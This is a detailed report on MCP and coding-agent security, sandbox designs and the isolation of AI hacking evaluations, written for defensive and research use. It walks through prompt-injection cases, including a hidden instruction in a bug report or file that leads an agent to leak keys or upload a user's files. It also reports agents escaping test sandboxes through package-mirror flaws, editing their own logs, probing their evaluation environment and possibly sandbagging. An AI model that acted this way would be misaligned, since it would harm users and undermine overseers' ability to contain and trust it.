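The problem also affects well-known projects. Researchers at the internet company Akamai used an automated tool to review about 300 official MCP servers. *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* describes the flaws they found in the servers for three databases, Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS. These included a failure to check database queries properly, missing authentication and data left open to anyone. The Pinot flaw received 10.0, the highest possible severity score. Three servers out of about 300 is a low rate, but each connected agents to a database that might hold an organisation's most important records.

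The security company OX Security and Anthropic have publicly disagreed about whether the way local servers start is also a flaw. On April 15, 2026, OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits would run any command given as the start command for a local server, even if no server started. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* gives the company's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and that a user had to approve the configuration change. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, Anthropic later updated its security policy to urge caution with local servers and to stress that developers were responsible for securing their code.

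Anthropic is right that a mechanism for starting programs has to start programs, and no general filter could reliably separate good commands from bad ones. The problem arose when developers let outsiders supply the command. OX Security found this in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, and said it had run commands on six live company services. OX's complaint about the default is fair, because tens of thousands of developers will not all notice that a harmless-looking settings field gives control of the machine. A sandbox around every new server would have limited the damage when developers missed this.

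### What the specification requires and recommends

The specification uses MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations that an implementer may set aside with good reason. Servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients call their tools and sanitize what they return. They MUST NOT accept an identifier from an earlier call as proof of the caller's identity. Clients MUST distrust a tool's annotations, such as a claim that the tool only reads data, unless the annotations come from a trusted server.

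Many of the protections a user might expect are only recommendations. Applications SHOULD let a person refuse any tool call, ask before sensitive operations and show the inputs before sending them, so that the user can spot any secret they contain. They SHOULD also validate results before the model reads them and keep a log. Authentication of connections to remote servers is also only recommended. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reported in June that the coming revision would mandate OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting access through tokens. But the published text only recommends that web-based implementations follow the protocol's authorization rules.

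A client that offers one-click installation of local servers MUST show the full, exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and get the user's explicit approval. The server SHOULD run in a sandbox with minimal default privileges and restricted access to files and the network. The guidance suggests using containers or the sandboxes built into operating systems, and letting the user grant more access when a server needs it.

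These priorities look wrong for security. The consent rule depends on developers' attention, which declined among Claude Code's users, while the sandbox works without that attention but is optional. A universal sandbox requirement would be difficult to write, though, because a server that manages files or controls a browser needs far more access than one that converts currencies. The NSA's more direct guidance, published two months before the revision, advises organisations to treat any tool call through MCP as potentially high-risk, isolate each tool with the operating system's own controls and filter outgoing connections through a proxy.

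The 2025 versions had already tightened the rules on tokens. In the June 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025) began requiring clients to state which server a token was for, so that a malicious server could not obtain one meant for another. The July 2026 revision goes further in several ways:

- Clients must keep credentials separate for each authorization service that issued them, and must check which service a response came from if the response identifies it.
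- Servers can no longer send requests of their own to the client. A server that needs more information replies that input is required, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached.
- Web requests must carry the name of the tool in a header, so that a gateway between client and server can block particular tools without reading the whole message. The server must reject a request whose header and contents disagree.
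- The protocol is retiring the feature through which a client told a server which folders to use. That feature could never confine a local server, which has the user's file permissions whatever the client tells it.

The change to server requests addresses one of the NSA's complaints, that MCP reversed the usual pattern by letting servers query their clients. It does not stop a malicious server from asking for something it should not have, because the server can include the same request in its reply. Old weaknesses will also persist for a while, because the retired features will work for at least twelve months and clients that support both versions are supposed to fall back to the old handshake when they connect to an older server.

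According to SC Media, Akamai's researchers also warned of new risks, including that attackers could alter the identifiers that now pass through the client and that secrets could leak through the new headers. The specification requires servers that use authorization to verify every request, and it recommends against putting passwords in headers, but both protections depend on the person writing the server.

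### What isolation contains

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, observes that "what the model understands can be as dangerous as what the code executes." A sandbox limits what the code can do. The table assumes that each local server runs in its own sandbox, with access to few files and a short allowlist of network destinations.

| Weakness | What isolation contains | What it leaves |
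|---|---|---|
| Malicious start-up command or package | Access to the rest of the machine and to other networks | Theft or damage of whatever is in the sandbox |
| Ordinary flaw in a local server | Most of the damage from a takeover | Misuse of the server's own data and credentials |
| Request forgery | Access to internal systems not on the allowlist | Requests to permitted destinations |
| Poisoned or changed descriptions | Direct theft by the server process | Instructions that the model follows with other tools |
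| One server steering another | Very little, if both serve the same agent | Calls that the second server accepts as normal |
| Confused deputy | Very little | Use of the server's authority for the wrong person |
| Permitted tool used for the wrong purpose | Nothing | The whole of the tool's authority |

A sandbox around the agent alone protects less. If the issue-tracker server runs outside the sandbox, a forged request comes from the server's network, and the agent's allowlist does not apply to it. Only the operator of a remote server can isolate it.

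Misuse of a permitted tool is the hardest to prevent, because the call looks the same as a legitimate one. The repair agent needs to post a reply to the bug report, and file and network rules can't distinguish a reply that contains an explanation from one that contains a customer's address. The remedy is to limit what the tool can do. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, cites GitHub's automated workflows, which run the MCP server in read-only mode and send any changes through a separate job with its own permissions. An allowlist also limits which tools the agent can see.

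The protocol's security guidance similarly recommends starting with a token that allows only low-risk reading and adding rights when an operation first needs them. But if the server does not specify which rights an operation needs, the client should request all the rights the server lists and let the user decide during consent. A developer can avoid this by manually issuing a token limited to one project.

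Keeping one server from steering the agent's use of another requires a different kind of separation. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that tools for public data stay apart from tools for sensitive data. For the repair agent, this would mean never using a newly downloaded server in the same conversation as the tool that reads customers' bug reports. The developer could still run them in two agents that do not exchange text, but would have to copy results between them by hand.

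## Sandboxes for coding agents and MCP servers, 2025 to 2026

The MCP specification leaves sandboxing optional, so the makers of coding agents decide how much of a developer's machine an agent can reach. Claude Code at first relied on users to approve its actions, which seemed reasonable because most were developers who could tell what a command would do. Anthropic found that approval fatigue set in within weeks. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They were watching for signs of trouble instead of checking each step. Oversight gets harder as commands grow longer and several agents work at once.

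With a sandbox, the developer decides once, before the work begins, that commands can write to the project folder and contact two package sites, and the operating system applies that decision to every command. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, also gives approval fatigue as a reason for fixed boundaries. Codex works within the boundary without stopping and asks for approval when a task needs to cross it.

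In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The company gave no sample size, period or method, so it is unclear whether the same people did similar work with and without the sandbox. Developers may read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, but the figure does not measure that or whether there were fewer accidents.

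The boundary has to be in place before anything from the project runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings during startup, and those settings could name a program to run. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait to read project settings until the user accepts the trust prompt.

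### How the products compare

Claude Code and Codex both use restrictions built into the operating system. They use Apple's Seatbelt framework on a Mac and bubblewrap, a small program that gives a process a limited view of the machine, on Linux. Docker Sandboxes, released in January 2026, runs the whole agent in a microVM.

Google's Gemini CLI also has a built-in sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) groups it with the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex, which do not give the agent its own kernel. A developer who wants a separate kernel can run Gemini CLI inside Docker Sandboxes, which supports all three agents.

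| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Seatbelt or bubblewrap; no sandbox on native Windows | Seatbelt, bubblewrap or a native Windows sandbox | MicroVM |
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes, for any agent started in it |
| Files | Commands write to the project and a temporary folder, and read most of the disk | Codex reads files and writes in the workspace | The current folder; the user copies in anything else |
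| Network | No outside site until someone approves it | Off | An allowlist that the user can change during a session |
| Local MCP servers | Outside the sandbox | The sandbox covers the commands Codex runs; MCP calls have their own approval rules | Inside, if the agent starts them there |

Claude Code's defaults are more permissive than the table suggests. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, as of June 2026 sandboxed commands could by default read saved cloud passwords and private keys, and they inherited any credentials in the program's environment. Only the network limit then kept commands from sending those secrets out. The documentation from October describes a setting that hides credential files and variables from commands, but only those the user lists.

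If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can ask to rerun it outside, and the user's permission settings determine whether a person, a second model or nobody reviews the request. Anthropic warns that a rule allowing a command also allows its retry outside the sandbox. A developer who once approved all uses of a download tool may therefore have approved unsandboxed downloads too.

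Users can turn the retry off. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn it back on, so whoever wrote the project could affect how tightly the user's machine confined it. Now, if the user turns the retry off, Claude Code keeps it off regardless of the project's settings.

Codex is stricter about the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes network access as off by default in the local sandbox, so the repair agent could run its tests but could not download a missing library until the developer allowed it. In the cloud version, a setup phase has network access and any secrets it needs to install software. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts and keeps the agent offline unless the user enables access, so a prompt injection that arrives while the agent is working cannot reach the secrets or, by default, the network.

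### The gap around MCP servers

Local MCP servers run outside Claude Code's shell sandbox with the user's full access. So do hooks, which are programs that Claude Code starts automatically at set points. Permission rules, rather than the sandbox, control the built-in file and web tools, so if a developer blocks shell commands from reading a folder, the built-in reading tool may still open it.

Suppose the developer of the web application has hidden a folder of private keys from the repair agent's shell and limited the shell's network access to the package source. The issue-tracker server is a local program that can attach files to bug reports. A stranger files a bug report that instructs the agent to attach one of the keys to its reply. The sandbox stops the shell from opening the key or contacting the tracker, but the agent's request goes to the server without passing through the sandbox.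 The server then opens the file with the developer's rights and uploads it over its own connection.

A sandboxed session can also change what runs outside the sandbox later. If it can write to the file that lists the user's MCP servers, it can add a server that starts with full access next time. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package that can confine a whole program, blocks writes to the project's main MCP configuration file. On Linux, however, the runtime builds its list of blocked files at launch and does not cover projects the session creates afterwards. Anthropic advises users to review those files after an unattended run.

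Codex always requires approval for an MCP tool call that the server labels as destructive, even if the server also labels it as read-only. This protection depends on the server labeling its tools accurately, and a malicious server can leave the destructive label off.

IronClaw, an agent whose developers made security a main aim, has a similar gap. Pirch and colleagues explain that when the agent calls a tool directly, the tool runs in WebAssembly and can access only the workspace and an allowlist of web addresses. Tools that it reaches through an MCP server do not get this protection. NemoClaw avoids most of the problem by putting the whole agent in a sandbox.

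The researchers also tried five attacks on the resources a sandbox should protect, such as stored credentials and the agent's own code. All five worked on OpenClaw, which does not use a sandbox by default. One worked on IronClaw, one on NemoClaw and none on Nanobot, whose optional sandbox the researchers had turned on. This is good evidence that sandboxes help, though the attacks did not specifically test IronClaw's MCP route. All four agents still leaked one user's data to another, because a sandbox around an agent does not separate the users who share that agent.

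Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, originally ran local MCP servers inside a virtual machine. Anthropic moved them out because they were hard to audit there, updates to the virtual machine broke the software they depended on, and some needed to reach programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to permit.

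These drawbacks are real, but not all of them justify giving every server full access. A server that needs one database on the laptop could connect to that database and nothing else. The policy also depends on administrators recognising a bad server in advance, and they may miss one. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, which describes four layers of protection around Claude Code for an open-source project, lists a malicious MCP server installed by the user among the threats it does not stop.

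Users can isolate local MCP servers by running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime can also wrap a single MCP server. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended work.

Remote servers still need separate attention, because a firewall around the user's environment cannot filter a connection that starts somewhere else. In OpenAI's service for developers who build their own agents, some MCP connections start in the user's environment and others start from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI tells developers to configure network access according to where each connection runs.

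### SideKernel, a research design

Putting the whole agent in a virtual machine offers stronger protection, but developers have to be willing to work in it. To make this less inconvenient, Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for running Claude Code on a Mac, described in an October 2026 paper.

One SideKernel command starts a new microVM with the current folder available inside it. The agent can read, change or delete anything in that folder, but elsewhere on the disk it can see only the individual files the user approves. A proxy on the Mac adds the user's Claude credentials to requests, so the agent does not need them inside the microVM. When the agent starts a web server for testing, SideKernel automatically makes it available in the Mac's browser. Users can also save the software they install for the next time they use it.

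Network control is less developed. SideKernel has a switch that blocks every outside destination except Anthropic's service, which Claude needs to run. It cannot yet allow other chosen sites while blocking the rest, so the repair agent would need access to the whole internet to install one library. SideKernel also keeps no log of the sites the agent contacts.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 yes-or-no tests of whether each had a particular feature built in.

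| Features tested | SideKernel | Docker Sandboxes | Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing files and the clipboard (9) | 8 | 6 | 5 each |
| Networking (5) | 3 | 5 | 3 each |
| Setting up and keeping an environment (9) | 8 | 8 | 4 each |
| Total (23) | 19 | 19 | 12 each |

The scores measure convenience and are very little evidence of how well the sandboxes contain an attack. For example, pasting a picture into Claude counts as much as having an allowlist. Prasakis developed SideKernel, designed the tests and did the scoring, and acknowledges the bias this creates. SideKernel has had no formal security review. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that a microVM can be nearly as convenient as working directly on a laptop.

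### A safer arrangement for the repair agent

Running the agent and its MCP servers in one sandbox protects the laptop, but does not protect them from one another. A malicious server could read the project files and use any connection the agent has. The arrangement below gives each server its own sandbox. Most of the other parts come from Anthropic's guidance on deploying agents securely.

- The agent and its shell run in a microVM with a copy of the project and a practice database. The microVM has no network card, only a local link to the programs that check its requests.
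- The issue-tracker server runs in a separate container and shares no files with the microVM.
- A gateway passes tool calls between the agent and the server. For this task, it permits reading bug report 418 and posting one reply to it.
- An egress proxy carries all outside traffic from both sandboxes and refuses any request that the task does not need.
- A credential service beside the proxy holds the developer's tracker login. It issues tokens that work for fifteen minutes and cover one project, and neither sandbox ever receives them.

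The proxy needs to check more than the destination. Claude Cowork's proxy once allowed traffic to Anthropic's service, which the product needs in order to work. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic replaced this check with one that also requires the session's token, so the proxy now rejects a key supplied by anyone else.

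Encryption makes such checks harder. Anthropic's sandbox runtime looks only at the site name that the program supplies and does not decrypt traffic, so code in the sandbox can sometimes reach a different site behind a permitted name. The proxy can decrypt the traffic, but then every program in the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate. For the tracker, a simpler solution is for the server to send its request unencrypted over the local link, and for the proxy to add the token and open the encrypted connection.

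When the agent has fixed the login code, it requests to post a short explanation on report 418:

1. The application in the microVM sends the tool call to the gateway.
2. The gateway checks the tool, the project and the report number against the rules for the task. It shows the reply to the developer, who approves it.
3. The gateway passes the call to the tracker server, which prepares a web request without a token.
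4. The proxy checks that the request posts one comment on report 418, obtains a token from the credential service, adds it and sends the request to the tracker.
5. The tracker's confirmation returns by the same route. The gateway records the call and passes the result to the agent.

Suppose report 418 contains a hidden instruction to copy the project's configuration file into a public project on the same tracker. The agent follows the instruction, reads the file and calls the tracker tool with the public project's name. An ordinary allowlist would allow the call because the tracker is an approved destination. The gateway refuses it because the public project is not part of the task, then returns an error to the agent and alerts the developer. If a malicious tracker server sent the same request to the proxy without a call from the agent, the proxy would refuse it for the same reason. If the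 proxy failed to check the project, the tracker should still reject the request because the token covers only the application's own project.

The task permits the agent to reply to report 418, so the agent could still put the configuration file in that reply. The developer might notice the file when approving the reply, and one prompt at the end of a job is easier to take seriously than dozens during it. Keeping live passwords out of the copy of the project is safer still.

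Several products already use parts of this design. Claude Code's cloud version keeps the real credential outside the sandbox. OpenAI's service for building agents cannot hide every key from the agent's code, so it provides a separate key that can only connect an environment. OpenAI tells developers to keep their more powerful application key outside the sandbox.

Research on gateways is promising but at an early stage. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system that examines tools before admitting them and then checks each call against the current task. It also considers combinations of calls. For instance, a weather tool can use the network, but the gateway may block network access after another tool has read private files.

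The researchers tested the system on 16 tools modelled on MCP servers, half of them malicious versions of real ones with unchanged descriptions. The best version judged 14 of the 16 correctly (88%). Giving the system the tools' source code exposed more dangerous behaviour but also made it reject more harmless tools. When checking calls, it classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, but it did substantially worse without the rules about combinations of calls. The same researchers wrote the rules and chose the scenarios, so the perfect score doesn't predict how the system would perform in a real office. The result does support checking calls in sequence, since two calls that look harmless can together cause a leak.

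A gateway is another program that can fail. Anthropic reports that the virtual machines and kernel filters in its products have held up well, but its own allowlist proxy let data out. Developers should keep the gateway's rules short and use established proxy software where they can.

### Permissions, logs and official guidance

Government agencies have begun to advise on agents as well as on MCP. In May 2026, six agencies published joint guidance on adopting agentic AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre led the work, and participants included the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Anthropic refers readers to the guidance for matters beyond containment, including governance and monitoring.

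Companies need logs to understand why an agent did something as well as what it did. A security program on a laptop may detect that Codex started an unusual process but cannot determine whether the user wanted it. OpenAI combines such alerts with Codex's logs of the original request, tool calls, approvals and network decisions. An AI system examines these records and passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or something more serious.

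Isolation can hinder security monitoring. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but the logs don't provide live monitoring, so a security team may learn of a theft only after the data is gone.

The agent should also be unable to edit the logs. Pirch and colleagues altered the logs of three of the four agents they tested, including NemoClaw, which runs in a sandbox. In the arrangement above, the gateway and proxy keep their logs outside both sandboxes. If a prompt injection leads the agent to misuse a permitted tool, even an accurate log may show only a normal, authorised call. Anthropic therefore favours inspecting tool results before they reach the model, despite the delay this adds.

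### When the sandbox breaks ordinary work

A strict sandbox may protect people less than a looser one if it breaks their tools and they switch it off. According to Anthropic's documentation, Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, the test program Jest can hang, and some command-line tools fail to verify secure connections on a Mac. Anthropic suggests running Docker commands outside the sandbox, but a broad exception for Docker greatly weakens the protection because it covers everything Docker can do with the user's full access.

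Prasakis's survey gives some support to this objection. Of the 33 respondents who had used a separate sandbox for coding agents, seven had stopped, and six of those seven said the security benefit was not worth the effort. Eight of the 33 complained about networking, and eight about having to set everything up again. SideKernel relaxes the usual deny-by-default rule to be easier to use.

The same survey suggests that people go without a sandbox more often because they have never considered one than because of broken tools. Of the 35 coding agent users who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. People who have never considered a sandbox probably would not find one and turn it on, but one that is on by default would still reach them.

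Only 26 of the 68 respondents who used coding agents (38%) were using a sandbox. Adoption among developers in general is probably lower, because a third of the 68 worked in security. But seven of the 35 who had never used a separate sandbox thought their agent's built-in one was sufficient, so some of them may have had protection that the 38% leaves out.

Anthropic's 84% reduction in prompts also counts against the objection, since it suggests that a sandbox can make work smoother. But the figure comes from Anthropic's own staff, who could presumably get help when a tool broke. On balance, the evidence favours turning the sandbox on by default, as Codex does, provided that exceptions are narrow and easy to make. A tool that needs one more folder or website can usually be given access to just that and stay inside the sandbox. Organisations can also require Claude Code to stop if the sandbox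 fails to start, and can disable retries outside it.

Some tools need more than a narrow exception. If the repair agent has to use Docker to start its practice database, the developer can run the whole agent in Docker Sandboxes, where the microVM has its own Docker service. The agent can then start and delete containers there but can't control those on the laptop.

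## Test environments before July 2026: disposable targets, dedicated machines and package mirrors

The repair agent's sandbox guards against accidents and hostile outsiders. Evaluators who measure how well a model can hack have a harder problem, because they give the model a vulnerable program or a small computer network, tell it to break in, and want it to try as hard as it can.

### Why evaluators turn the safeguards off

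Companies release their strongest models with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. If a model fails a hacking test with the classifiers on, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or a classifier stopped it. The company needs to know which, because classifiers can fail and it has to decide how strong to make them. Evaluators therefore run safeguards-off tests, which remove the classifiers to measure the most a model can do.

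In its technical report on a July 2026 security incident, OpenAI states that it ran ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, without its production classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, can also switch off developers' filters as a trusted partner. AISI's *Incident Report* describes this as common practice in the field.

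A released product needs less isolation because it has other safeguards. OpenAI's products add instructions to the model, and some have a second model review risky actions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the test's own infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that running the model with ChatGPT's production software and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. This is the company's own figure and may be a best case, but it suggests that evaluators remove a great deal of restraint when they test a model without that software and those instructions, and the sandbox has to make up for it. Many tests also involve unreleased models, so nobody yet knows what the sandbox must withstand.

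### The life of a disposable target

A disposable target is a system that an evaluator builds for one test, fills with nothing of value, and destroys or resets afterwards. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a web application like the one the repair agent was fixing. The evaluator could use Inspect, the testing framework that AISI released as open-source software in May 2024. According to the November 2026 version of AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of Inspect's documentation, the test would go as follows:

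1. The evaluator builds two images, one for the agent's container and one for the application. An image is a saved copy of software and files from which any number of identical containers can start. An image's name can point to different contents after its publisher issues an update, so an evaluator who wants a fixed target identifies the image by a fingerprint of its exact contents.
2. Inspect starts the containers and copies in the test's files. These include invented customer records and a flag, a string of characters that the model should be able to read only by breaking into the application.
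3. The model attacks. Inspect passes its commands to the agent's container, which can contact the application over an internal network with no outside connection.
4. Inspect logs the run, and a scoring program checks whether the model's answer contains the flag.
5. When the task is finished, Inspect deletes the containers, images and networks. Each attempt has its own sandbox, so none inherits the damage from another.

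The flag is a string that marks success, so the evaluator doesn't have to rely on the model's own claim to have broken in. But it proves only that the model obtained the string. A model that found the flag in a forgotten backup would get the same score as one that broke through the login page, and the evaluator would have to read the log to tell them apart.

Many early targets came from public capture-the-flag contests, in which people hunt for flags hidden in deliberately vulnerable programs. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute began building its own simulated networks, called cyber ranges, because the contest puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and seldom included defenders monitoring the system.

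### Credentials, storage and traces of earlier work

A target is disposable only if its container is deleted after each run and it holds no real credentials, including the evaluator's as well as the application's. Each test needs a key to call the model. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. Inspect can therefore keep the key away from the agent.

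Inspect also has a "local" option, which runs the model's commands directly on the evaluator's machine. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, blocks this option in Hawk, its platform for running Inspect tests. METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that the commands could otherwise access the credentials and files of the program running the test.

Damage to shared storage can carry over from one run to the next. If a container can write to a folder on the host, an agent might alter the configuration file there and give later tests more privileges than the evaluator intended. Inspect therefore blocks writable host folders unless the evaluator overrides the rule. Evaluators can instead copy the files into the sandbox or share a folder that the agent can only read.

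Traces of the evaluator's other work are harder to remove. For AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put the OpenClaw agent in a sandbox and told it to find out how and why they had deployed it. The agent found the institute's name in network settings and security certificates, and inferred an employee's full name from a username in the settings. One request to the model service returned more than a thousand names of customised models, which the agent used to work out a timeline of the institute's research. The researchers tried to hide these clues after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information.

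The experiment shows that a sandbox can reveal a lot even when it contains no passwords, but the agent was told to look, so it doesn't show how often agents would do so unprompted. An agent could pass the information to an outside service or use it to find something to attack. It could also work out that it was in a test and behave differently, perhaps by deliberately doing badly. Removing every detail may not help, because an empty environment can also suggest a test. A good target therefore replaces real details with invented ones, such as a fictional company with plausible staff and old files.

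### Simulated tools

Simulating the tools takes less work than building a target. The evaluator describes some tools to the model, records the calls it makes, and returns invented results. If the model calls a tool to delete a database, the testing program can report success even though no database existed.

In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a simulated sandbox to study what happens when one model delegates a harmful task to another. They gave six models 49 hazardous tasks. In the version with tools, the second model had four tools relevant to the task and four irrelevant ones. It made a malicious tool call in 65% of the tasks when both roles used DeepSeek-V3.2, in 35% with GPT-5, and in none with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

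The tools also let the researchers distinguish harmful text from malicious tool calls. GPT-5 in the second role fully carried out 49% of the tasks by their measure, which includes harmful text, but made malicious tool calls in only 35%. An evaluator who read only the text would have overestimated how often the model tried to act.

These figures measure willingness to attack, not whether the attacks would have worked. A real break-in depends on how the system responds at each step. If the model probes the web application's login page, a simulation has to make up the response. A wrong guess could give the model an opening that no real application has, or hide one that the model should have found. Simulated tools are therefore suitable for testing what a model will attempt, but a test of hacking skill needs working software to attack.

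### Containers inside virtual machines

AISI released its sandboxing toolkit for Inspect in August 2025 and helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt it. Under the accompanying guidance, evaluators consider three kinds of isolation separately: which tools the model gets, how well the sandbox protects the host, and what the model can contact over the network. The toolkit offers Docker containers for simple tests, Kubernetes (which manages large groups of containers) for more complex ones, and virtual machines for high-risk work.

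Evaluators can also nest these layers by running the agent in a container, the container in a virtual machine, and Inspect outside both. An agent that breaks out of the container reaches the virtual machine's file system, where the evaluator can leave a flag, but it would still have to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) describes AISI's March 2026 benchmark, which uses this layout to test safely whether models can break out of containers.

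Nesting follows Babcock and colleagues' 2017 advice to stack dissimilar barriers. It does not restrict network access, and Inspect makes it fairly easy to leave the network open by mistake. Inspect turns off the container's network if the evaluator supplies no configuration. But the web application test needs two containers, so the evaluator writes a custom configuration, which replaces Inspect's entire default. Docker then provides outbound internet access unless the evaluator restricts it.

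The container's network rules do not cover a search tool that runs on the model provider's servers, just as they do not cover remote MCP servers. METR advises evaluators to treat such a tool as network access and to leave it off in high-risk tests unless the test is about that tool.

Stronger isolation can slow tests down. As of December 2026, METR's strictest microVM network records every program the agent starts. On half a processor, a loop that launched programs one after another started about 35 a second, compared with about 410 on the microVM network without that recording. The slowdown hardly matters for a model that spends most of its time waiting for a website, but compiling a large program could take much longer.

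### What a dedicated machine adds

An agent that escapes from a sandbox on a shared machine may gain access to other people's work. Running risky tests on a dedicated lab machine limits the damage from an escape to a computer that its owner already expected to wipe.

The separation also protects against mistakes in the software that divides a shared system among its users. AISI describes a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other users' workloads and data. An attacker had to chain five steps to exploit it, and the institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A frontier model found it for less than £150 in usage fees. On a dedicated machine, the same flaw would have exposed only other tests.

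Graphics processors are another reason to use separate hardware. None of METR's hardened sandboxes can give an agent direct access to a graphics processor, so the part of a test that needs one runs in an ordinary container, which shares the host's kernel. If the test also runs untrusted code, METR suggests dedicated infrastructure, or other precautions such as cutting off internet access and having a person approve actions.

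A dedicated machine has to be bought and reset, and it may stand idle between tests. Routine jobs also take longer without an internet connection. To use Inspect offline, an evaluator downloads the images and Inspect's helper programs on a connected computer, then copies them across. Inspect can check that every image is present before it starts. Someone also has to copy over security updates, which are easy to forget on a machine that never goes online.

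A completely disconnected machine can test only a model that runs on it or on hardware beside it. Most of the strongest models run on their developers' own servers, so an outside evaluator needs at least one connection for Inspect to call the model. The sandbox should not be able to use that connection. The lab machine also needs its own network, because an agent that takes over the machine could otherwise attack other computers in the office.

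### OpenAI's research environment

OpenAI faced the same choices on a much larger scale, because its research environment served training as well as testing. Each run had its own isolated container, which could include a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI wanted to give the agent a usable computer and separately control what that computer could contact.

Network rules varied because some workloads were meant to run with no internet or tools, while others needed limited browsing or package installation. An agent practising on spreadsheets and one learning to research a topic online could use similar containers with different network access. This was flexible, but safety depended on someone choosing the right rules for every workload.

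OpenAI installed software through package mirrors, which are internal services that supply copies of public packages. One was JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted itself. When an agent installed a library, its container requested the library from the mirror instead of the public source. OpenAI expected this to reduce direct contact with outside systems and make installation more reliable, for example by letting a test continue when a public package site was down.

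Workloads that needed the web could use an optional service called WebCache, through which OpenAI enforced its rules for internet content centrally. The company wanted to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic and visits to prohibited sites. It also wanted to see and attribute each model's network activity.

Many workloads logged in to the Artifactory mirror with the same credential, which worked against that last aim because the login alone could not identify which run had made a request. Agents could also leave files in the mirror for other agents to find, which broke the separation between containers. Unlike a disposable target, this shared storage remained after a container was deleted.

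The mirror was also a complex program, and an agent could make it contact the internet, which is another case of Lampson's transitivity problem. In July 2026, agents reached the public internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory.

OpenAI says the design balanced security and usefulness according to its understanding of the threat at the time. That balance was reasonable for an agent that would install a library and continue its task, but poor for ExploitGym, where models ran with the filters off, were told to find and exploit software flaws, and could reach a program where exploiting its flaws gave access to the internet.

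AISI left internet access open in its cyber tests so that models could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems but did not protect anyone on the internet. AISI's other evaluations had detailed network controls. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and later acknowledged that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

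### When the target is wrong

Errors in a target can spoil a test's results even if nothing escapes the sandbox. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

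The model started on its own machine, connected to the network but without login credentials. To succeed, it had to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research department's Windows systems. This goal is more realistic than finding a planted flag, because a real intruder would also want the password. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

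The institute had intended the models to break into the network's outward-facing computers first, but a mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected internal services from the start. The mistake endangered nobody, because the internet was off and the company was fictional. It did mean that the test couldn't establish whether either model could have broken in from outside. Both could take over the network once inside, which is still a serious capability because real attackers often get inside with a stolen password or by deceiving an employee.

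The router error was one of several conditions that affected what the test measured. The table is based on the limitations listed in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Condition | Effect on the measurement |
|---|---|
| The router gave the models extra starting access | The test skipped the first stage of the attack |
| Some Windows protections were off because they worked badly with nested virtualisation | The models did not face a defence for stored credentials that a real network might have |
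| No security staff or AI system responded to the attack | The test did not measure whether the models could avoid being caught |
| The systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | The models may have used flaws that a fully updated network would have fixed |
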